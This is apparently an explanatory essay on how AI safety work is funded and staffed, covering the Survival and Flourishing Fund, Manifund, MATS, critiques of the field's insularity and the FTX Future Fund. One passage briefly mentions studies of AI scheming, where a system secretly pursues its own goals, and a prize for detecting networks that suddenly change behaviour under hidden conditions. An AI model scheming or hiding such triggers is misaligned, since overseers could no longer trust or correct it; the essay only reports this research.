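Staff review works best for large grants. Staff can support a group for years, and they can help create organizations that nobody has yet applied to start. Coefficient Giving is trying to do this more often through *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of AI safety initiatives. But the method takes a lot of staff time, which Coefficient Giving describes as scarce. A detailed call for proposals also encourages researchers to propose what the funder already wants. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, warned in his annual letter against treating grantees "almost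 like subcontractors".

The team changed its approval process for the 2025 call to move faster. Its grants totaled $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, and averaged less than $800,000 each. Faster approval leaves less time to find problems, but a project can lose its best people while waiting for an answer.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: valuing each further dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, and relies on outside evaluators called recommenders. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people served in 2025, divided among a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. They included Nate Soares, the AI ethics researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Three chose to remain anonymous.

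Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars to a group would do and how quickly that value falls as the group receives more. Software uses these estimates to simulate how the money would be divided. The recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss and revise their estimates until the last meeting. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also let funders adjust the final amounts.

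A simplified example shows how this differs from averaging. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each and take turns giving $100,000 to the group where they think it will do the most good, taking account of what the group already has. They value each successive $100,000 as follows:

| Group | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 1 | 6, 4, 1 |
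| Documentary film | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1 |

Ana first funds the laboratory (10), and Ben funds the film (8). Ana then funds the course (7) rather than giving the laboratory more money (6). Ben gives the course a second grant (4). In total, the laboratory receives $100,000, the course $200,000 and the film $100,000.

A committee that averaged the scores would give $200,000 each to the laboratory and the course. The film would get nothing, because its average score for the first $100,000 is 4. The SFF's method, by contrast, lets one enthusiastic person fund something that a colleague considers worthless. This helps if good projects often divide opinion. It is a drawback if Ana has noticed a serious flaw that Ben has missed, although she can try to persuade him during the discussions.

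The method also rewards dishonesty. Suppose Ana pretends that the course's first $100,000 is worth only 5 to her. The software then gives her second $100,000 to the laboratory, and Ben, who values the course at 6, pays for it even though they both want it. The laboratory now has $200,000, and the course and the film have $100,000 each. The total value of the grants rises from 22 to 23 by Ana's true values and falls from 23 to 22 by Ben's.

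In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz says the SFF is unusually good at keeping participants from gaming the system and at excluding those who try. This depends on trust among a small number of people and would be harder to maintain with hundreds of evaluators.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave some weight to the average view. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each group's total combined the recommendations of the three tracks with those of a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". The round distributed $19.86 million. In 2025 the SFF allocated about $34 million to 89 organizations, with about 86 percent going to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity.

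For 2026 it planned to give $20 million to $40 million. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists $14 million to $28 million for the main round and $2 million to $4 million for each of three others, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applicants have to be incorporated organizations, so the process is little use to a researcher who wants six months' salary. It is also slow. Groups that applied between April and July had to wait until autumn for an answer.

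### Small grants and regranting

The Long-Term Future Fund was set up in 2017 to make smaller grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Its managers evaluate applications and recommend grants, and applicants don't need to found an organization first. In 2021, for example, the fund gave $50,000 to support John Wentworth's independent research on AI alignment. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 by this fund and three related ones.

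Small grants can take nearly as much work as large ones. Ten hours spent on a $20,000 application is 50 times as much time per dollar as ten hours spent on a $1 million application. EA Funds' *December 2021* report acknowledged that its explanations had become shorter because the managers had more grants and limited time. It also predicted that smaller donors would not give enough, leaving the fund mainly dependent on larger funders. In 2026 the fund was in transition and warned of delays, which are especially hard on applicants waiting for a salary.

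Manifund, founded in 2023, gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgment. They can act within days, and they publish their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million. In the year from spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million, averaging roughly $14,000. The smallest was $50, toward an experiment on reducing people's need for sleep.

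Regranting works well when a specialist knows of something that a general grantmaker would miss. For example, the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers that he thought had "fallen through the cracks" of the existing funding system. But regrantors don't always form their opinions independently. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that his opinion was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

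Letting many people make grants alone makes any given project more likely to find a supporter, whether or not it deserves one. If each of 22 regrantors independently has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^22, or about 68 percent. The same calculation applies to a good but obscure project that each regrantor has a 5 percent chance of appreciating. Regranting is therefore safest for projects that can do little damage if they fail, such as a workshop or a software tool.

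Regrantors also fund well-known research groups. The largest recipient that year was Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors, about 18 percent of everything they gave.

### Splitting the bill

When several donors like the same project, each has a reason to wait, because if someone else pays, the donor who waited can keep the money for projects that nobody else wants to fund. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, is meant to solve this problem by dividing the cost in proportion to what each donor gives in the round. If one donor gives $9 million in the round and another gives $1 million, and both want to fund a $500,000 project, the first pays $450,000 and the second pays $50,000.

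The platform adapts the SFF's technology for a wider group of donors, who can follow evaluators, bring their own or choose grants themselves. They can see nearly all the evaluations before committing money. An evaluator receives 2 percent of the money donors entrust to them, so one who attracts $5 million earns $100,000. This pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what wealthy donors already like. Mowshowitz, who agreed to evaluate grants for the platform, worried that it might damage his and the other evaluators' ability to think clearly. He said this had not happened to him at the SFF.

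*Introducing Lightcone Commons* put the expected size of the first round at about $20 million. In SFF rounds, recommenders normally considered an application only if it had won a small advance grant, called a speculation grant, although they could make exceptions. *Lightcone Commons*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a plan to drop that requirement. Evaluators would then consider more unknown applicants but also have to read more weak proposals.

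### How much each funder gives

No official record covers all this giving, so the estimates below rely on public grant lists, announcements and plans. Some 2026 figures may include causes other than AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
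| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its work on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The table may count some money twice, because one funder can give through another.

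On these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Its 2026 figure is particularly uncertain. In March, Berger wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he would rather prepare for growth in 2027 and 2028. If that giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about a third.

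### Why the totals conflict

In a Jacobin article criticizing effective altruism, Jacob Davis used an online grants database to show that Coefficient Giving gave nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million (about 58 percent) to long-term and existential risks in 2025. Global health and development received about $150 million (18 percent). These figures seem to contradict Zachary Robinson's claim that global health has received much more than AI for many years.

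The various figures for Coefficient Giving in 2025 measure different things:

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $157 million |
| Published grants from its AI fund and its fund for global catastrophic risks | $400 million |
| Long-term and existential risks, including pandemics | $490 million |
| All grants in the database | $840 million |
| All money it directed | Over $1 billion |

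The database probably leaves out some grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that staff decide whether to publish each grant, and that a grantee's request or a backlog can delay publication. But Robinson's claim would still be wrong for 2025 even if all of the missing $160 million or so went to global health. That cause would then have received about $310 million from Coefficient Giving, well below $490 million.

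The difference is smaller for effective altruism as a whole, because GiveWell also raises about $300 million a year from other donors. Adding that to the $150 million gives $450 million, close to what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks, so the two causes received similar amounts in 2025.

Robinson's claim holds up better over a longer period. The Against Malaria Foundation alone has raised $1.14 billion since it began, though not all of its donors are effective altruists. That is roughly as much as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who tracks and criticizes groups warning of AI catastrophe, counted for all work on existential risk from AI. Fortune (2025) reported her total as more than $1 billion, from a handful of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

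Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about as much as it may spend on AI safety. But by the end of November it had paid for only 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants, worth $373.4 million, according to Reid. The comparison therefore depends on whether one counts commitments or payments.

Adding up payments across many organizations can count the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes it to a laboratory, counting both payments produces a total of $20 million, although the laboratory received only $10 million. Adding pledges to past grants can also inflate a total, because the pledged money may never arrive.

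The Bull Moose Project gave a far larger figure than Weiss-Blatt's. It put Coefficient Giving at the center of a donor network that it said had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of these numbers and calls it deceptive. The Post's account puts the combined total for political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds malaria nets and farm animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much goes to AI.

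### Companies and governments

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but they probably spend more than philanthropists do on some kinds of technical work. According to Berger's letter, safety staff at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. A hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers, at an average cost of $2 million each, would spend $200 million a year on them before adding computing costs. That is more than Coefficient Giving's technical program spent in 2025. Company researchers have access to the most advanced models, but they depend on their employer for their salaries and can't always publish what they find.

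The companies' grants to outsiders are easier to see, and some are small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 for research on models that anyone can download. The grants are credits for the company's own model-training service, so they can cover experiments but not researchers' living costs.

Governments have begun to fund the same research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, a coalition led by the institute, whose funding has reached £27 million. That total is roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025. If all of it went to the first 60 projects, they would receive £450,000 each on average. The total excludes the institute's own researchers, so it doesn't cover all British spending on AI safety.

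EA-linked donors therefore seem to dominate grants to independent AI safety groups, but not the funding of safety work as a whole. Critics who describe the field as owned by effective altruists often miss this distinction, as do supporters who describe it as poor.

### One large donor and a small circle

In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still provided about four-fifths of all the money it directed that year. A group that Coefficient Giving rejects may struggle to find a comparable sum elsewhere, and a researcher who expects to apply there has a reason not to criticize it.

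Manifund's records give some support to this worry. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lightcone Commons, received $135,000 from four regrantors in the year starting in spring 2025. One regrantor wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from "the usual suspects", and another that it "can't get funded from many of the usual places". These comments show why applicants value having other funders to turn to, but they come from people who like the organization and don't show that the funders who refused were wrong.

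New funders are making the field less dependent on one foundation, but they may be less independent of each other than they appear. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, and Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects that both men's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI. If Anthropic's staff donate as expected, the field will have more donors whose wealth depends on the same industry.

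A single very large donor also has advantages. Coefficient Giving can fund a whole organization without waiting for others, and it can keep paying when a cause is unpopular. An existing grantmaker with a large endowment behind it was valuable when the FTX Future Fund, another large EA funder, collapsed in 2022. The obvious remedy for concentration would be for other donors to give more while Good Ventures maintains its giving.

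Davis argues that effective altruism has become a way of spreading money around a "self-selecting community". He says the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships that Coefficient Giving supports serve as a playground and safety net for a privileged group. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants. Berger, for example, disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined the staff of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which Coefficient Giving funds.

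Under the policy, grant investigators list their relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient Giving's lawyers may then recommend telling the people who approve the grant about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer or replacing the investigator. The organization also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. These rules can stop investigators from funding friends they have reported, but they do less about shared beliefs. If the reviewer, the investigator and the applicant all learned about AI risk from the same people, they may overrate the same kind of project even if none of them has a personal interest in it.

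Paying people inside a community isn't proof of self-dealing, though. A foundation that funds cancer research pays oncologists, many of whom know each other, and patients benefit if the research succeeds. AI safety grants are meant to benefit everyone whom a dangerous system might harm. But no one can count the catastrophes a safety grant prevented the way cancer researchers can count surviving patients, so outsiders have to rely more on the judgment of the people who receive the money.

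The charge is also too broad for the movement's spending as a whole. Its largest promise is the $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, most of which will pay for health programs in poor countries. Some of the proceeds from AI may also go to such programs. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had promised the charity future equity from those investments, so any profit from AI would help pay for bednets. Davis's charge is better supported for AI safety spending, where the same few hundred people often advise the donors, review the proposals and do the work.

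## Recruiting and training researchers

According to Coefficient Giving, the AI safety field was so small when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015 that most of the early grants went to training programs and young research centers. Other effective altruists offered career advice and ran student groups and courses. By 2026 the best-known fellowship had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places.

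### How people enter the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape the future, and chooses a career in reducing its risks. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models. Effective altruists have built organizations to help people at most of these steps.

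80,000 Hours gives career advice through written guides, a podcast, a job board and individual conversations. For most of its history it recommended work on several problems. In 2025 it announced that it would focus most of its new effort on helping people work on AI, because its leaders thought that AI as capable as people might arrive by about 2030. If they are right, a student who spends six years on a doctorate may finish too late to help. But people who are still deciding which problem to work on now get advice from an organization that has largely chosen AI.

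Campus groups often begin with a reading group. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a criticism from inside the field, warns that members may skim the readings and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments, in some cases even after noticing that they are confused. They may then do useless research or put off experienced machine learning researchers with weak arguments. The post also considers the counterargument that people can do useful work without understanding in detail why AI might be dangerous. This is more plausible for an engineer on an established team than for someone choosing a research question.

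Introductory courses are more structured and leave better records. In 2022 a course run from Cambridge offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. Its organizers judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. When they checked later, 123 did so roughly full time. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted such a career, so the course may only have helped them reach it sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest, and the organizers believed most of them would not have entered the field otherwise.

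The course cost about £1,400 per new worker if it deserves credit for all 105, and about £7,500 if only for the 20. Both figures are small compared with a researcher's annual salary.

Recruiting is worth only as much as the work the recruits eventually do, though figures like these make it look better than research. *Now what?*, a post on LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who brings two similar people into the field has done more than they could by working alone. The post points out that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do any research.

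### MATS, from five fellows to several hundred

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) began as a student project, which Open Philanthropy backed with $250,000 in 2019. It ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now employs a few dozen people and runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. It admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

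MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, their mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from the UK AI Security Institute and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. MATS also provides housing, computing and a stipend, which it cut from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24 after hearing from alumni. Some fellows stay on for an extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75 percent of the 36 people in that extension published their results in some form, and that conferences accepted 57 percent of the published work.

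MATS (2026) describes how it chose its summer 2026 cohort. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. For the experimental research track, language models then scored the remaining applicants, giving half the weight to research skills, 35 percent to technical ability and 15 percent to soft skills. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made around 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 people.

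MATS's selection process separates weak applicants from strong ones much better than it ranks the strong ones. In three earlier cohorts, the information in the applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not mentors' ratings of their work. These results suggest that luck matters a great deal near the cutoff, but they don't show that rejected applicants were just as good, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted.

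### How much credit MATS deserves

Coefficient Giving's annual letter repeats MATS's report that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security. But MATS's own *Apply to MATS 9.0* gives a figure of 80 percent, only for alumni who finished before 2025, and does not specify full-time work. More than 200 of them were at organizations that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 80 percent figure therefore includes people whose employers also build the most powerful AI systems.

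*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a similar number from an earlier survey. Of those who responded, 78 percent were working on alignment or on keeping AI under control, 49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent as independent researchers. But only 72 people answered, or 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programs, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others worked in the field, to about 90 percent, if they all did. People who left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share is probably below 78 percent.

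A funder also needs to know how many MATS fellows would have entered the field without the program, which even a perfect count of those who entered would leave out. MATS selects about one applicant in twenty, mostly from people who already want this career and have the skills for it, and many of them would have found another way in. If 80 of every 100 fellows enter the field after MATS, the program added 20 people if 60 would have entered anyway, but 60 people if only 20 would have.

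There is some evidence on whether MATS fellows would have worked on AI safety without the program. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what fellows said they might have done that winter instead, with more than one answer allowed. Twenty-four percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent mentioned a job at a technology company that did not involve alignment. Rejection doesn't always end people's interest either. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. But Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety research group he runs, "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. About 10 percent of alumni have co-founded an AI safety organization, and a few successes of that kind could matter more than the average fellow's career.

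MATS could measure its effect on people's careers much better by choosing at random among qualified applicants, an idea its co-director, Ryan Kidd, has discussed. Suppose MATS drew lots to fill 100 places from 200 strong finalists, and two years later 80 of those admitted and 50 of those turned away worked in AI safety. MATS would then estimate that it had raised participants' chance of working in the field by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Until such a lottery is run, following the 63 people on the waiting list would be a cheaper but rougher test.

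Even a lottery would not show whether fellows take jobs that the losers would otherwise have filled, in which case MATS changes who works in the field without making it much bigger. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill makes a researcher more productive wherever they work, while a résumé or reference mainly helps one candidate get a job ahead of another, though it can also help an employer find the right person. The 123 respondents were self-selected, and MATS itself treats their answers as an upper bound on its effect.

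### How many people work on AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is the most detailed recent estimate. It uses full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The author listed 70 technical organizations and 49 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people in each. For the big companies, he counted only teams that worked full time on safety or on understanding how models work internally. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that he had listed one organization twice.

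A third commenter noted that each new version of the count had raised the figures for earlier years, suggesting that the previous versions had missed people. If the latest version does too, its count of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 percent too low, which would put the whole field at about 1,400 to 1,700. But part of the upward revision came from a change of method. The new count gives every organization its present size from the year of its founding, so it lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the figures for the early years, so the author's estimate of 21 percent annual growth in technical staff is probably too low for the organizations he covered.

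All these totals are below the "few thousand" alignment workers cited in the movement's online introduction. Part of the gap may come from part-time workers and from academics who also research other subjects. Unless the counts miss many people, MATS has trained a large share of the field. Eighty percent of its 446 fellows is nearly 360 people, which would be a third of a field of 1,100 or more than a fifth of a field of 1,700.

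### Who takes part

Nolan and Forlini report that in the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey of itself, 70 percent of respondents leaned left politically, 68.8 percent were male and 75 percent were white, and their average age was 32.4. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the survey reaches people who follow the movement's channels and care enough to answer. It probably represents committed members better than it does people who give to a recommended charity once a year. It also provides little information about AI safety researchers, many of whom would not call themselves effective altruists.

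Surveys of AI safety researchers have mostly not asked whether they entered the field through effective altruism. In 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics, most of them recruited through a conference that attracts both groups. About 71 percent worked in universities, 91 percent lived in North America or Europe, and they had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field. The survey covered their disciplines, their methods and the obstacles to studying people. It did not measure how many had come through effective altruism, a figure that would interest both critics and defenders of the movement.

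### The charge of uniform thinking

Ahmed first met people from this community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She began the study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to make a small, close group much more influential. She explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that she and her colleagues started by looking at the grants of his FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned with existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

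"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" describes four kinds of activity that sustain the AI safety community and reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. For instance, a forecast that powerful AI is close gives a student a reason to change careers, and career advisers direct the student to a research program. The student's first papers then appear on a forum where like-minded readers quickly build on them, often without peer review. Prizes can attract outsiders, but their funders usually choose the question.

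Ahmed found that recruits tended to come from a few disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy. They also tended to read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Outsiders sometimes joined for the money. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching without looking into the ideas behind the funding.

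Ahmed's study explains how such a community could come to think alike, but the same description fits many young sciences, which also have founding texts, favorite journals and friends who review each other's work. To show that AI safety researchers think too much alike, someone would have to measure their opinions and compare them with those of another field. Ahmed also recalls meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

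Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, said that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. This account fits MATS's analysis of its admissions, which found that a reference from an AI safety organization helped applicants more than any other kind of reference but predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly.

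It is harder to establish whether this has led research astray. Transformer's best example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and rediscovered their methods. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work. But Hendrycks is himself prominent in the field, so the dispute is also evidence that its members disagree. Transformer published the criticism even though it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

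A group of researchers quoted in the same article worries about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compare this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who wanted to see language saw it in ambiguous behavior. People who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to find it in an experiment. The researchers want stronger evidence because they take the danger seriously.

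Working among friends saves time. Hobbhahn notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Alignment researchers can get detailed criticism on LessWrong within days. But critics there are likely to share the author's assumptions, and quick discussion is least likely to catch mistakes that everyone shares.

### A broader field and stricter rules

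One answer to Ahmed is that AI safety has always been broader than the community she studied. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches that ended in November 2023. The most common subject was how systems cope with noisy or unusual data. The least common of the eight kinds of risk they identified was undesirable behavior, which includes the problem of getting a system to accept correction. They want a definition of the field that includes people who care about safety but not about human extinction.

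The review shows that many engineers work on safe AI without any connection to effective altruism. It does not show that the community around LessWrong has become more varied, because it left out forum posts and most preprints, where that community publishes much of its work. Its search terms also included words such as "robust", so some of the people whose papers it included may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers.

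*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology paper, maps who writes papers with whom and finds that people with experience of both universities and companies connect the two. The field is also recruiting from new disciplines. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to begin with a problem in language they already know. It lists open questions and mentions ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. For a first project with a mentor, it suggests MATS or SPAR, a larger program that people can join remotely and part time. It also lists funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Although the newcomers bring different training, many will pass through the same programs and apply to the same donors as other AI safety researchers.

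Stricter rules for research might help more than a wider mix of people, because they could expose a mistake even if everyone in the field shared it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that funders, conferences and laboratories could apply to papers. One principle requires independent verification. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim.

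The pilot covered only ten papers, and finding no cases among them is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 28 percent. Navaie did all the coding himself, but he plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. The pilot shows a weakness in alignment research, but it doesn't show that close networks caused it, because he has no matching sample from the rest of AI research, where he says independent verification is also limited.

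Verification takes time and money, and young researchers gain little from repeating someone else's experiment. A fellow with 12 weeks to produce a paper has even less reason to try. A funder could change this by paying for replications or setting aside part of a grant for an outside team to check the result. Navaie thinks the evidence for a claim should become stronger as the harm from being wrong becomes greater and harder to reverse. Under his code, a speculative forum post could stay quick and informal, but a result that a company relied on to release a powerful model would need confirmation from people who didn't help produce it.

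## Accepting a donor's money: Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

In 2022 many effective altruist organizations accepted grants from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. AI safety groups lost grants he had promised them, and some had to give back money they had already received.

### From earning to give to FTX

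Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he had lunch with MacAskill. Torres dates the lunch to 2012, while TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, dates their first meeting to 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give.

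The argument depends on counterfactual impact. Suppose a charity pays $60,000 a year for a job that several applicants would do almost equally well. A graduate who takes the job adds little, because someone else would have done it. If the graduate instead earns $300,000 as a trader and gives away half, the charity can hire two and a half more people. The calculation leaves out any harm the trader does at work.

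Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In the autumn of 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, started a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research. They planned to donate half of its profits. One early employee told TIME that nearly all the early employees were effective altruists. The first backers were too. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

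In April 2018 four of the managers confronted Bankman-Fried with a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he stayed. When he stayed, they resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a few allies, including Caroline Ellison, who later became its chief executive. In the spring of 2019 he started FTX, an exchange that held its customers' money. Alameda was supposed to trade with its own money. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to pay for Alameda's trading, his own investments, political donations and gifts to charity.

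### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund on February 28, 2022, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the staff planned to give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran the Fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser.

The staff wanted to test several ways of giving money away quickly. An update by the FTX Future Fund (2022) shows what they had committed by the middle of June:

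| Method | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million |
| Projects found by staff | 25 | $73 million |
| Total (amounts rounded) | 262 | $132 million |

More than 100 regrantors each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended giving him a grant. The Fund approved it within a day, and he turned down an offer from a law firm so he could work on biosecurity. But more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

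The open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the Fund financed 4 percent of them. Most of the good applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the field, though the staff had hoped the call would attract technology founders from outside the movement.

AI projects received 76 of the 262 grants but only $20 million, or about 15 percent of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76. Their largest was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant based on language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million through the open call to work on alignment with his students. Smaller sums went to a summer course on machine learning safety, a new survey of AI researchers' predictions, and prizes. One competition offered $50,000 for ways to tell whether a neural network will suddenly change its behavior under certain unknown conditions.

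This was a lot of money for the field. In under four months, the Fund's commitments to AI came to more than 40% of what Open Philanthropy's technical safety team would give in all of 2024.

Published totals for the Fund vary. The June figure of $132 million is the most reliable because the Fund published it with a full breakdown. Fortune (2022) reported $160 million as of September 1. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives the same figure for that date but describes it as the staff's commitments alone, and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. That would bring the total to about $210 million, which is plausible because commitments other than regranting had already reached about $100 million in June. All these figures count promises, so the amount that reached grantees was smaller.

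### The collapse and the trial

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The Fund's team announced its resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023), and warned grantees that the Fund would probably not honor its commitments. The five who signed the team's letter, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, called the outcome heartbreaking and offered to answer grantees' questions as private individuals.

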